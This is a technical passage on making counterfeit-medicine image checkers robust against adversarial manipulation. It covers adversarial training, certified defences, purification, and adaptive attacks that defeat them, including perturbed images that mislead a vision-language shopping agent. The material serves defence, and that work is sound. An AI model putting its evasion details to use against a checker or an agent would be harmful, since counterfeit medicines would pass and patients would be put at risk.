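Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, tried adversarial training on a small dataset, about the size a packaging company might have. They trained five networks on 2,637 photographs of skin lesions, labelled benign or malignant, and attacked them with a budget of 4 grey levels. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, from 87.7% to 82.3%, but raised its accuracy under attack from 12.7% to 73.8%. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, reached only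 0.15% accuracy under attack.

The ConvNeXt result is encouraging, partly because a version of that network did well on the Lacoste emblems. But some of the other results look wrong. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 correctly classified 60% of the unaltered pictures but 83% of those altered with a one-step attack, although an attack should make a model less accurate. The network may have learned to recognise traces of the attack, or something may have failed in training. Neethunath and colleagues ran each experiment once and used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the ranking of the networks needs confirmation.

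A small developer can most practically start with an existing network already made robust on a large image dataset, then continue adversarial training on images of medicine packs. An early RobustBench entry that used pre-training has a robust accuracy of 54.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for the model by Madry and colleagues, which has the same clean accuracy. The two networks also differ in other ways, so pre-training may not account for the whole gain. Applying this approach to medicines also assumes that features learned from images of animals and vehicles help with ink and lettering.

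A public starting point also helps the attacker, because a robust substitute is much more useful to a counterfeiter than an ordinary one. When Madry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model using an ordinarily trained copy, accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. When they adversarially trained the copy too, accuracy fell to 64.2%.

### When the fake is too close to the original

Some counterfeits look so similar to the genuine pack that no training method can make a classifier robust on both. Let $g$ be a photograph of a genuine pack and $c$ a photograph of a counterfeit, and suppose they differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. Their midpoint, $m=(g+c)/2$, then differs from each by at most ε. To be robust at ε on both photographs, the classifier would have to label $m$ genuine because it is within ε of $g$ and counterfeit because it is within ε of $c$, but it can give $m$ only one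 label.

If a fake differs from the genuine pack by no more than 6 grey levels, no classifier can be robust to changes of 3 or more levels on both. The benchmarks allow changes of 4 and 8 levels. Madry and colleagues note that, at the extreme, an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniform grey and fool any classifier.

Photographs vary with light and angle, so the limit depends on the closest pair of genuine and counterfeit images. A genuine carton may look more like the counterfeit under a dim lamp than in daylight, which tightens the limit.

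The linear checker shows how adversarial training responds. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two photographs at input $i$ and $w_i$ the weight there. If every weight has the helpful sign, the gap between the two values of $z$, after the attacker has done the worst to both pictures, is

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\big(|d_i|-2\epsilon\big).$$

An input widens the gap only if the two photographs differ by more than 2ε at that input. Suppose the counterfeit has a blue panel that is 6 levels too dark across 10,000 inputs, and one wrong letter that differs by 150 levels across 45 inputs. All the weights have size 0.001, and the budget ε is 4.

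| Flaw | Contribution without an attack | Contribution after the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong blue | 0.235 | −0.078 |
| Wrong letter | 0.026 | 0.025 |

An ordinary checker would rely mostly on the blue panel, which provides nine times as much evidence as the wrong letter. Adversarial training would push the panel's weights towards zero and keep the letter, whose 150-level difference would withstand a budget of almost 75. But the letter is only 15 pixels in size, and a counterfeiter can hide it under a price sticker or correct it in the next print run. The robust checker would then have no evidence left.

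Resolution also affects the limit. Suppose a line on the counterfeit is 0.02 mm too thick, printed in dark ink (pixel value 50) on white board (200). On a 150 mm carton shrunk to 224 pixels across, the extra ink covers 3% of a pixel and changes its value by about 4.5 levels, so the budget has to stay below 2.3. At 4,000 pixels across, the same ink would cover about half a pixel and change it by 80 levels if the lens were sharp enough, which is another reason to analyse close-ups.

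Tramèr and colleagues found that even models with certificates can fail to respond to small but important differences between images, a flaw they call excessive invariance. When a packaging checker accepts a photograph of genuine packaging, a certificate around that photograph guarantees that the checker will also accept every image within the perturbation budget, including any image of a counterfeit.

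A developer can ease the limit by defending against attacks on only one class. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained detectors to separate one class from everything else, and attacked only the pictures outside that class. For a packaging checker, that would mean training on attacked counterfeits and unaltered genuine packs. The $2\epsilon$ in the sum becomes $\epsilon$, so a fake that differs by 6 levels rules out budgets of 6 or more, rather than 3 or more. In the example, the blue panel would contribute +0.078 and stay useful at a budget of 4.

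Yin and colleagues tested the method on general pictures. On CIFAR-10, their best system raised the average change an attacker needed from 1.1 to 1.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They also found that the step size Madry and colleagues used in training gave their detectors no robustness, so a developer can't simply copy that setting. A checker trained this way would give little protection against a saboteur who alters pictures of genuine packs. That may be acceptable to an inspector, who can take another photograph, but it is less acceptable to a manufacturer whose honest sellers depend on a marketplace's filter.

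Counterfeiters don't have to stay within a budget of 8 grey levels. The printed attacks that fooled the printer classifier typically changed pixels by 25 to 56 levels. Robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network on CIFAR-10 scored 47% at 8 levels, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32, where guessing would score 10%. A checker would need a large budget to resist a visible printed pattern, but a very small one to keep noticing a good fake.

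### Guarantees from random noise

An adversarially trained classifier may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack than those it has been tested against. One way to prove robustness is to train the network so that a program can calculate bounds on its output for every change within the budget. One such model on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 grey levels. The strongest attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images that withstand them, but the model's accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

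Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. The program makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this majority vote can withstand. For a checker with two classes, if a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the winning answer, no change smaller than

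$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. The size of the change is again the square root of the sum of its squares, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The proof shows that the worst case for the defender is a straight boundary between "genuine" and "counterfeit", because no other shape lets the attacker reach an even vote with a smaller change to the photograph. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the counterfeit side, a straight boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the photograph, since 90% of the area under a bell curve is on one side of that point. The attacker therefore has to move the photograph at least that far to split the vote evenly.

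With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An attacker limited to this radius could change one input by 82 grey levels, 100 inputs by 8 levels each, or all 150,528 inputs of a 224-pixel picture by only 0.2 levels each. The attack on the linear checker changed every input by 2 levels, so its size was about 3.0, more than nine times the certified radius.

More agreement between the noisy copies gives a larger radius, but a program can only estimate $p$ from the copies it makes. If 1,000 copies all agree, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 0.95, which is still only 0.6 grey levels per input. A server can run 1,000 classifications for a disputed shipment, but it probably can't run that many for every patient with a phone.

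Stronger noise extends the certified radius but hides detail. A σ of 0.25 means typical noise of 64 grey levels per pixel value. A shade that is 6 levels wrong across a large panel might still show up, because the noise averages out over thousands of pixels, but a slightly thickened line would not. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, which is 0.33 grey levels per pixel value when spread evenly. They found no other certified method that worked on pictures of that size at the time.

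*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later improvements, including adversarial training of the network behind the vote, which extends the radius. It also notes that ordinary bell-curve noise certifies the same distance in every direction. Researchers have developed other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes. These could suit packaging, where a developer might want the classifier to tolerate large changes in a blank margin and almost none in a security seal, but nobody appears to have tried them on packs.

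### Covering up a patch

Stickers need a different guarantee, because a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. *PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any image classifier and covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks. The developer chooses the largest patch to defend against, then positions the masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. As *PatchCURE* (2023) summarises the method, each mask has to be $p+s-1$ pixels wide, where $p$ now stands for the width of the patch in pixels and $s$ for the distance between neighbouring masks.

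Suppose the patch is 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture, which is 2% of the area, or about 21 mm on a 150 mm carton. Six positions across and six down, 33 pixels apart, need masks 64 pixels wide. The check then runs as follows:

1. The program makes 36 copies of the photograph, each with one mask, and classifies them. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority answer and adds a second mask in every position.
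3. If all the double-masked versions of one such copy repeat its answer, that answer becomes the verdict.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, the majority answer stands.

One of the 36 masks hides the patch completely, so the classifier's answer for that copy depends on the package alone, and adding a second mask shouldn't change it. If the patch is still visible in a copy, the classifier may give the wrong answer, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and show that the answer is inconsistent.

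To certify a test picture, the developer takes it without a patch and classifies it under each of the 36 single masks and all 630 pairs. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the chosen size can change the verdict, whatever its pattern. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) uses "certified robust accuracy" for the share of test pictures that pass, which is a lower limit on accuracy under a patch attack. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the picture, five times the area of the patch that fooled the grocery recogniser. Checking a picture in use takes at least 36 classifications in this example, and more when the masked copies disagree.

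However, the method can hide the only evidence that a product is counterfeit, just as it would hide an adversarial patch. This is a serious weakness, because a counterfeit can then pass without a sticker. Suppose the classifier recognises a fake only by one misspelt word, small enough for a mask to cover. It labels most of the 36 copies "counterfeit", but labels the copy with the word covered "genuine". The program then adds second masks to that copy. Because the word stays hidden, every answer is "genuine", and the counterfeit passes.

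This doesn't happen if the fake has enough flaws in different places, since two masks can't cover them all. A developer can encourage the network to use several flaws by training it on partly covered pictures, as PatchCleanser already does. Another option is to flag a pack whenever any masked copy is classified as counterfeit. This catches a patched fake if the network can still recognise it as counterfeit with one mask in place. But every genuine pack is then checked 36 times, and if each check had an independent 1% chance of error, 30% of genuine packs would be flagged. The true figure should be lower because the errors would overlap heavily in practice. A saboteur could still make any pack fail with one sticker.

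Later work has mostly refined PatchCleanser. The 2023 paper on classifier training improves the network's accuracy on masked pictures, which raises the accuracy that the developer can certify. *PatchCURE* reduces the computation required and can apply the masks to the network's intermediate results instead of the photograph. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with several labels and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label pictures. A checker that gave separate verdicts on the logo, the seal and the drug's name could use that extension.

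### Threats outside the guarantees

Each method protects against the kind of change that its developer chose in advance.

| Manipulation | Adversarial training | Randomized smoothing | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint computed change to an uploaded file | Harder, within the training budget | Blocked if smaller than the certified radius | No guarantee |
| Strong pattern printed across the carton | Little help unless training included it | No guarantee | No guarantee |
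| One computed patch within the size limit | Little help unless training included it | No guarantee | Blocked if the picture without the patch is certifiable |
| Two patches, or one that is too large | Little help unless training included it | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Sticker over the only visible flaw | None | None | None |
| Coloured or dim light | Little help unless training included it | No guarantee | No guarantee |
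| Perfect reprint, refilled vial or borrowed photograph | None | None | None |

Changes in lighting fall far outside the smoothing guarantee. A lamp that brightens every pixel value by 10 levels makes a change of size 15, almost fifty times the certified radius of 0.32. The checker may still give the right answer in such light, especially if the developer trained it on varied photographs, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

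A certificate also applies only to the version of the image in which the developer measured the change. If that version is the logo after the software has found, cropped and straightened it, an attacker can target the detector instead. A faint change to the uploaded file may shift the crop by a few pixels, which changes the classifier's input by far more than the radius. Because smoothing works with any classifier, the developer could add the noise to the uploaded file and treat the whole pipeline as the classifier. The guarantee then covers the detector as well, but a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 36 million colour values, and a radius of 0.32 spread evenly over them allows a change of about a hundredth of a grey level in each.

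## Detecting or removing a manipulation before classification

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can process each photograph before classification. The software can clean every photograph to try to remove any manipulation, or look for signs of manipulation and reject suspicious photographs. Both approaches can work well against attackers who don't expect them, but they usually do much worse against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Cleaning can also remove a counterfeit's printing flaws, because these may be as faint as an attacker's changes.

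### Compressing, rounding and resizing

The fastest defences are ordinary image operations that take a fraction of a second. JPEG compression represents each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Reducing the colour depth from 8 to 5 bits rounds the 256 levels of each colour to 32, about 8 levels apart. Random resizing changes the scale by a small, random amount each time, so the attacker can't predict where each pixel will land. All three rely on the manipulation being finer or fainter than anything the classifier needs.

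Rounding pixel values can leave an attack as strong as before. Suppose an attacker raises pixel values by 2 levels and the software rounds them to the nearest multiple of 8. The change disappears in about three-quarters of the pixels but grows to 8 levels in the rest, which cross a rounding boundary, so the average change is still about 2 levels. The linear checker from earlier adds up 150,528 inputs, so only the average matters, and the attack still raises $z$ by about 1.18. This assumes that pixel values are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, which sensor noise makes likely in a phone photograph. In a computer-drawn panel of one flat colour, all the changes could disappear.

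Random resizing is a greater obstacle to attackers, but still a limited one. Shifting the attack on the linear checker by a single pixel made it useless, but an attacker who prepared for nine positions could overcome this by increasing the change from 1.7 levels to 6.2.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured how much JPEG compression helps protect an agent, a program that looks at a web page or photograph and acts on it. The agent was built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. In one test, it answered questions about text in photographs whose pixel values an attacker could change by up to 8 levels. Against the full set of attacks, it scored 22.8% with no defence and 57.1% after heavy compression. Without the one attack prepared for compression that heavy, the score after compression rose to 66.9%, so part of the apparent protection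 in that higher score came from attackers having prepared for the wrong setting.

### Comparing answers across altered copies

A detector can classify a photograph twice, once as received and once after a change that shouldn't affect the result. If the two results differ, it treats the photograph as manipulated. This assumes that the change is less likely to alter the result for an unmanipulated photograph than for a manipulated one.

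In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) compared each picture with a copy whose pixel values had been rounded and sometimes smoothed. They rounded simple pictures more coarsely than detailed ones, because an attacker usually has to change a simple picture more. The detector caught 95% of 21,673 adversarial examples, and 97.8% of the pictures it flagged were adversarial. The second figure depends on the mix of pictures in the test and would be much lower where attacks are rare. Liang and colleagues say the detector makes attacks harder, which is fair, but 67% of attacks still succeeded when the attackers knew about it.

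Feature squeezing, a similar method, compares class scores instead of just the answers. It makes three simplified copies of the image, one with fewer colours and two with different kinds of smoothing, and adds up how much the class scores change for each copy. It flags the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold. *ShuffleDetect* (2023) gives the recommended threshold for general photographs as about 1.21, out of a maximum of 2.

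That setting would be a poor choice for a packaging checker with two classes. If the "genuine" score falls, the "counterfeit" score rises by the same amount, so the total change is twice the change in either score. The attack on the linear checker raised the score from 27% to 54%. Even if squeezing undid the attack completely, the total change would be only 0.54, and the detector would not flag the image. A developer would have to choose a lower threshold, which would flag more unmanipulated photographs.

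*ShuffleDetect* cuts a picture into 16 squares, rearranges them in 100 ways and classifies every version. If more than about half of the versions are classified differently from the original, it flags the picture as manipulated. The idea is that shuffling disrupts an attacker's pattern more than it disrupts a recognisable object. In tests on ten CNNs, it caught every attack aimed at one chosen wrong answer and about 88% of those aimed at any wrong answer.

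The detector also flagged 32.7% of unaltered pictures, which would give the inspector with 9,900 genuine packs more than 3,200 false alarms. A stricter setting reduced the false alarm rate to 15%, but detection of the harder group of attacks fell to 66%. Checking each picture took about 8 seconds, although several processors could share the work. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so these results apply only to attackers who don't also try to fool the detector.

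Which detector performed better depended on the attack. Against projected gradient descent used to produce any wrong answer, feature squeezing caught 94.7% of attacks and *ShuffleDetect* 83.8%. Against an evolutionary attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve the returned scores, feature squeezing caught 40.6% and *ShuffleDetect* 94.5%. A counterfeiter could run this kind of attack using a public app that shows scores, so a developer who tested feature squeezing only against gradient attacks would greatly overestimate how well it detects them.

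Shuffling is probably unsuitable for cartons. A shuffled photograph of a bear still contains fur, but shuffling a carton breaks up its words and logo, so a good checker should call it counterfeit. The detector would then flag nearly every genuine pack. A checker that examines only ink texture might tolerate the shuffling. Both predictions are inferred from the method, since the tests used general photographs.

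### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. To purify a photograph, the software adds random noise and has the model remove it in several steps. The noisy picture is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta,$$

where $x$ is the photograph, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, η is bell-curve noise, and α sets how much of the picture remains. At α = 0.9, the typical noise is 40 grey levels, enough to bury a computed change of 2 or even 8 levels. The model reconstructs a picture from what it has learned about ordinary images, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction.

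Diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it, works if the noise is stronger than the manipulation but weaker than the important content. According to *NADD* (2026), designers often use little noise to avoid degrading unaltered pictures, which limits protection against strong attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly smooth the manipulation until it has less effect. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found diffusion purifiers particularly sensitive to colour variation, which is a concern because people photograph medicine cartons under different lamps.

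Lin and colleagues measured how much purification reduced the agent's accuracy on unaltered photographs containing text. Many purifiers first shrink the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model can handle. This lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying the picture in overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points, but that figure relied on a vote over 20 purified copies. Without voting, the average loss was about 11 points. Each copy took 1.4 seconds on a high-end processor, so 20 copies made one after another would take about 28 seconds. An older procedure with 200 denoising steps took 64 seconds per copy and was no more accurate.

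Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from damage to the text. Purifying only the areas with text reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole image, while purifying only the rest had no measurable effect. Attacks confined to the letters succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area elsewhere. Leaving small print unpurified to avoid damaging it therefore leaves the most useful target open to attack.

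### When cleaning removes the evidence

A program that reads words needs only enough detail to recognise the letters, whereas a packaging checker may need to notice that a letter's outline is slightly too thick. The likely effect of purification on such a flaw follows from a formula quoted by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*. For an ideal purifier, the probability of producing the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the photograph $x$ is proportional to

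$$p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

Here $p(\hat{x})$ is how likely the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is under the distribution of images the model has learned. The exponential shrinks as the reconstruction departs from the photograph. A model trained only on genuine packs gives a much higher $p(\hat{x})$ to correct printing, but when the photograph shows a counterfeit, the exponential favours the printing in the photograph.

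The table applies the formula to three flaws from the previous section. Each number shows how many times more probable the model must rate the correct version before it is equally likely to correct the flaw or keep it.

| Flaw on the counterfeit | Light noise (α = 0.9) | Heavy noise (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Line slightly too thick: 4.5 levels across 150 inputs | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Blue panel slightly too dark: 6 levels across 10,000 inputs | about 10⁴³ | about 64,000 |
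| Wrong letter: 150 levels across 45 inputs | about 10¹²² | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The purifier would almost certainly correct the line, so the classifier would receive an image that looks more genuine than the actual pack. The panel should survive light noise but might not survive heavy noise. These results are calculated for an ideal purifier, not measured on packs, but they suggest that a model trained on genuine cartons could repair the flaws that a careful counterfeiter leaves. Training it on counterfeits as well would help it preserve flaws that investigators already know about.

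Working at full resolution should reduce the problem, because the same thick line then differs by up to 80 levels over thousands of inputs and the purifier would keep it. But a 12-megapixel photograph has 23 times as many pixels as the web pages that Lin and colleagues purified in about one second, so purifying each copy would take more than 20 seconds.

Compression and smoothing also weaken fine printing detail, so a checker that relies on printing dots or a copy detection pattern should analyse the original image.

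At worst, cleaning a photograph can make the classifier pass a counterfeit it would otherwise have caught. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original photograph and passing a pack only if the classifier judges both versions genuine. An attacker then has to fool the classifier on both. This rule causes more false rejects, because a genuine pack can fail on either version. It also doesn't help a genuine pack that a saboteur has altered, since the original photograph still fails.

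### Why early results looked too good

If the software rounds the pixels before classifying them, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack stalls. Researchers call this an obfuscated gradient. The defence looks strong, but pictures that would fool it still exist.

Attackers can get round a cleaning step by running it as normal but calculating the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this works against JPEG compression and smoothing because they barely alter most pictures, but much less well against diffusion models, which alter them more. Against randomised defences, attackers average the gradient over many runs, as they do over lighting conditions when designing a printed pattern.

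Three papers showed that weak tests had often misled researchers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they examined. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. By 2020, researchers proposing defences often included adaptive attacks in their own tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. This result shows that designers' own adaptive tests were often too weak, although it can't be taken as a failure rate for the whole field because the team selected its targets.

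*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) credits part of its defence's robustness to operations that block the attacker's gradient, but *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that making gradients hard to compute does not necessarily make a defence robust.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purification seemed at first to be an exception to this pattern, but Kassis and colleagues attribute much of its reputation to two mistakes in testing. Earlier researchers calculated gradients through the many denoising steps inaccurately. They also usually judged an attack on one purified copy of the image, although the noise differs each time and the classifier might have misclassified another copy.

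*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard, was less successful against these purifiers than projected gradient descent averaged over many random runs.

The table shows how DiffPure, a standard diffusion purifier, performed in the corrected tests on CIFAR-10. The gradient attacks had a budget of 8 grey levels.

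| Attack | Correct on all ten purified copies | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| Approximate gradients | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| Exact gradients | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| Smooth changes, exact gradients | Not reported | 3.1% |

The smooth changes in the last row spread over neighbouring pixels, and Kassis and colleagues limited them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a number of levels. Noise obscures a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but it averages out over a wider area, so a smooth change remains largely intact. The attack succeeded even against a vote over 128 copies. It reduced the accuracy of three classifiers on ImageNet to between 0% and 0.4%.

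Exact gradients also let the attacker target the purifier. It is a neural network, so a change to the photograph can steer it towards a reconstruction that the classifier gets wrong. MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the photograph only as a guide, had a reported accuracy of 92.7% under attack. With the gradients corrected, its accuracy fell to 25.8% when the classification was decided by majority vote.

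*TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers drop to 0% under the smooth attack on CIFAR-10 and reports that its own purifier resists it substantially better. Given the record of designers' tests, outside researchers need to test that claim by trying to break the purifier.

Repeated attempts are a particular risk for a public app. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing a random defence once underestimates this risk. If an altered photograph passes after 20% of purifications, someone who uploads it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass. If the app instead purifies ten copies of each upload and requires at least six to look genuine, a single upload has only a 0.6% chance of passing. Voting protects the app only while fewer than half of the copies fool the classifier, and with the smooth attack, well over half do.

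Smooth changes matter for medicines because a printed pattern has to be fairly coarse for a camera to capture it. Purification may therefore fail to remove a pattern designed for print, although these experiments tested only altered image files.

### Are these defences worth keeping?

Supporters of imperfect defences argue that they make attacks harder and stop attackers who don't adapt to them. An experiment by Lin and colleagues tests this argument. Their agent had to choose the right item from five on a shopping page, where an attacker had altered the photograph of a wrong item by up to 64 levels per pixel value. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 pages.

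| Defence | Accuracy lost without an attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression made almost no difference to the strongest type of attack, even though the attacker was unaware of the defence. Without compression, that attack fooled the agent on 37 of the 60 pages. The attacker had designed some of the changes to survive the compression and resizing that websites routinely apply. Anyone who prints a pattern on a carton must similarly design it to survive being photographed, so simple cleaning methods are likely to add little protection against printed attacks.

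Diffusion purification does much better. It stopped most attackers who did not know about it and still helped against those who did. The last column is probably too favourable, because the attack averaged over only two random runs per step. Kassis and colleagues, who used up to 128, warn that small samples give unreliable gradients. Lin and colleagues describe their own figures as upper limits.

A counterfeiter may be able to get past a defence without knowing about it, because testing prints with a public app tests the classifier and its defences together. Random purification slows this search. A borderline picture can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so the counterfeiter needs more queries to tell whether a change helped. Random purification is therefore more useful when the app also limits queries.

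Purification, like adversarial training, is easier to justify for a marketplace than for an inspector who photographs packs directly. If it lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, the inspector would flag about 300 more of every 9,900 genuine packs. It would help the inspector mainly against printed patterns, where the evidence for purification is weakest. A marketplace can also wait half a minute before publishing a listing. It could save time by purifying only the photographs that the classifier has already passed, since an attacker seeking a false accept gains nothing from the others.

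## Checks that do not depend on the image model

Robust training and image cleaning both rely on an image model, so a counterfeit that fools the model still passes. A service can also control how people take and submit photographs, or check something that a printed pattern can't change, such as a serial number in a database or the chemistry of a tablet. These checks also have weaknesses, and several reject honest users.

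### Controlling the photograph

If an app accepts only pictures taken live with the phone's camera, a seller can't upload a file with every pixel set in advance. The manipulation then has to work after being photographed, which in the printing experiments usually required a visible change. The server can also send a one-time number with each request and refuse any picture that comes back without it, which stops people from resubmitting old photographs. However, someone with a modified phone can feed the app a stored file in place of the camera's picture. Phone makers offer checks for modified phones, but a developer who requires these checks shuts out people whose phones are too old to support them.

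The app can ask the user to photograph a randomly chosen part of the carton, such as its left end. Someone photographing a picture of a carton on a screen can't turn it to show that end. This check doesn't detect a physical counterfeit box, and it is difficult for users with poor sight or unsteady hands. It also can't stop a seller from photographing a genuine box and sending the buyer a fake, because controlling how the photo is taken doesn't establish that the photographed pack is the one delivered.

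Taking one picture with the flash and one without can defeat a coloured lamp. Suppose a spot on the carton reflects a share $r$ of the light that falls on it, the room provides light $A$ and the flash adds $F$. The two pictures then record $r(A+F)$ and $rA$, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$r(A+F)-rA=rF .$$

The lamp's contribution cancels out, whatever its colour. This works only if the carton stays still, the phone keeps the same exposure and the software gets the light readings before the phone adjusts their brightness. In bright sun, $F$ is so small that sensor noise hides it, and on foil the flash causes glare. A printed pattern remains after the subtraction because it is part of $r$. The classifier must also be trained on flash pictures, since the pill recogniser described earlier performed badly on pictures taken with flash on a dark background.

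Requiring several views helps less than it seems to, and how much it helps depends on the rule for combining them. The table assumes that a genuine pack has a 1% chance of failing on each view, independently of the others.

| Rule | Genuine packs flagged | Passed with a weak pattern (fools 10% of views) | Passed with a strong pattern (fools 60% of views) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 1% | 10% | 60% |
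| Two of three views must pass | 0.03% | 2.8% | 65% |
| All three views must pass | 3% | 0.1% | 22% |

A majority vote stops a weak pattern but slightly helps a strong one. Requiring every view to pass stops more of both but triples the false rejects. The views of one carton are not really independent, and attackers who average over capture conditions design patterns that work across many views. Against them, the attack's 22% success rate could rise most of the way back to 60%. The problem is worse with video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

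### Limiting what the service gives away

According to the NIST report, recent black-box attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries. If each account is limited to 20 scans a day, 1,000 queries would take one account 50 days, but someone with 50 accounts could finish in a day. A pharmacist unpacking 300 cartons would also reach that limit almost at once. Asking for a pharmacy licence or a verified phone number makes extra accounts harder to get, but it also deters patients who want to check one box privately.

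A better defence is to detect the attacker's trial-and-error search, which produces long runs of nearly identical pictures that a server can count across all accounts. But a pharmacy scanning one batch also produces such runs, as does a patient who tries again in better light. Slowing the replies after the first few similar pictures harms these users less than blocking them.

Coarse answers reduce what a counterfeiter can learn from each query. A verdict of "genuine" or "counterfeit" carries at most one bit of information, whereas a score in whole percentages can carry up to 6.7 bits. Adding a third answer, "unclear", raises the maximum to only 1.6 bits, but a counterfeiter who receives it learns that the latest sample has nearly passed. The service can avoid this by giving the same reply to unclear and counterfeit packs, such as "ask a pharmacist to examine this pack", but the patient then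 can't tell a doubtful case from a dangerous one. The app can still ask for a sharper picture before classifying the pack, because blur is easy to measure separately.

Human review of unclear cases is slow. Cypheme's system set aside about 3% of its images, which would be 306 of the inspector's 10,000 packs. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 25 hours, during which patients may be waiting for the medicine. A successful attack can also make the model confidently label a counterfeit "genuine", so that the pack never reaches the reviewer. The service should therefore also send a random sample of confident passes for review. In the earlier attack example, 60 counterfeits passed among 9,861 packs. Reviewing 1% of the passes would have a 45% chance of finding at least one of them, which is enough to start an investigation. The reviewer needs the pack itself as well as the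 photograph.

### Serial numbers in the European Union

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive requires most prescription medicines to carry a serial number and a seal. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out how the number works:

1. The manufacturer gives each pack a product code, a batch number, an expiry date and a random serial number of up to 20 characters, and prints them in a square barcode. The chance of guessing a valid serial number must be below 1 in 10,000.
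2. The company that markets the medicine ensures that these details are in a shared database before the pack goes on sale.
3. Wholesalers scan returned packs, and packs from suppliers other than the manufacturer, the licence holder or its appointed distributor.
4. The pharmacist scans the pack when supplying it. If the database holds an active entry with the same product code and serial number, it marks the entry as used, which the regulation calls decommissioning.
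5. If there is no active match, the system raises an alert. A pharmacist who has reason to think the pack may not be authentic must withhold it and inform the authorities.

The scanner only reads characters and the database only compares them, so neither produces a score that an attacker could raise above a threshold. Unlike a public app, the database accepts queries only from users whose identity and role the operator has verified, so patients can't use it to check a box at home. It also logs every operation.

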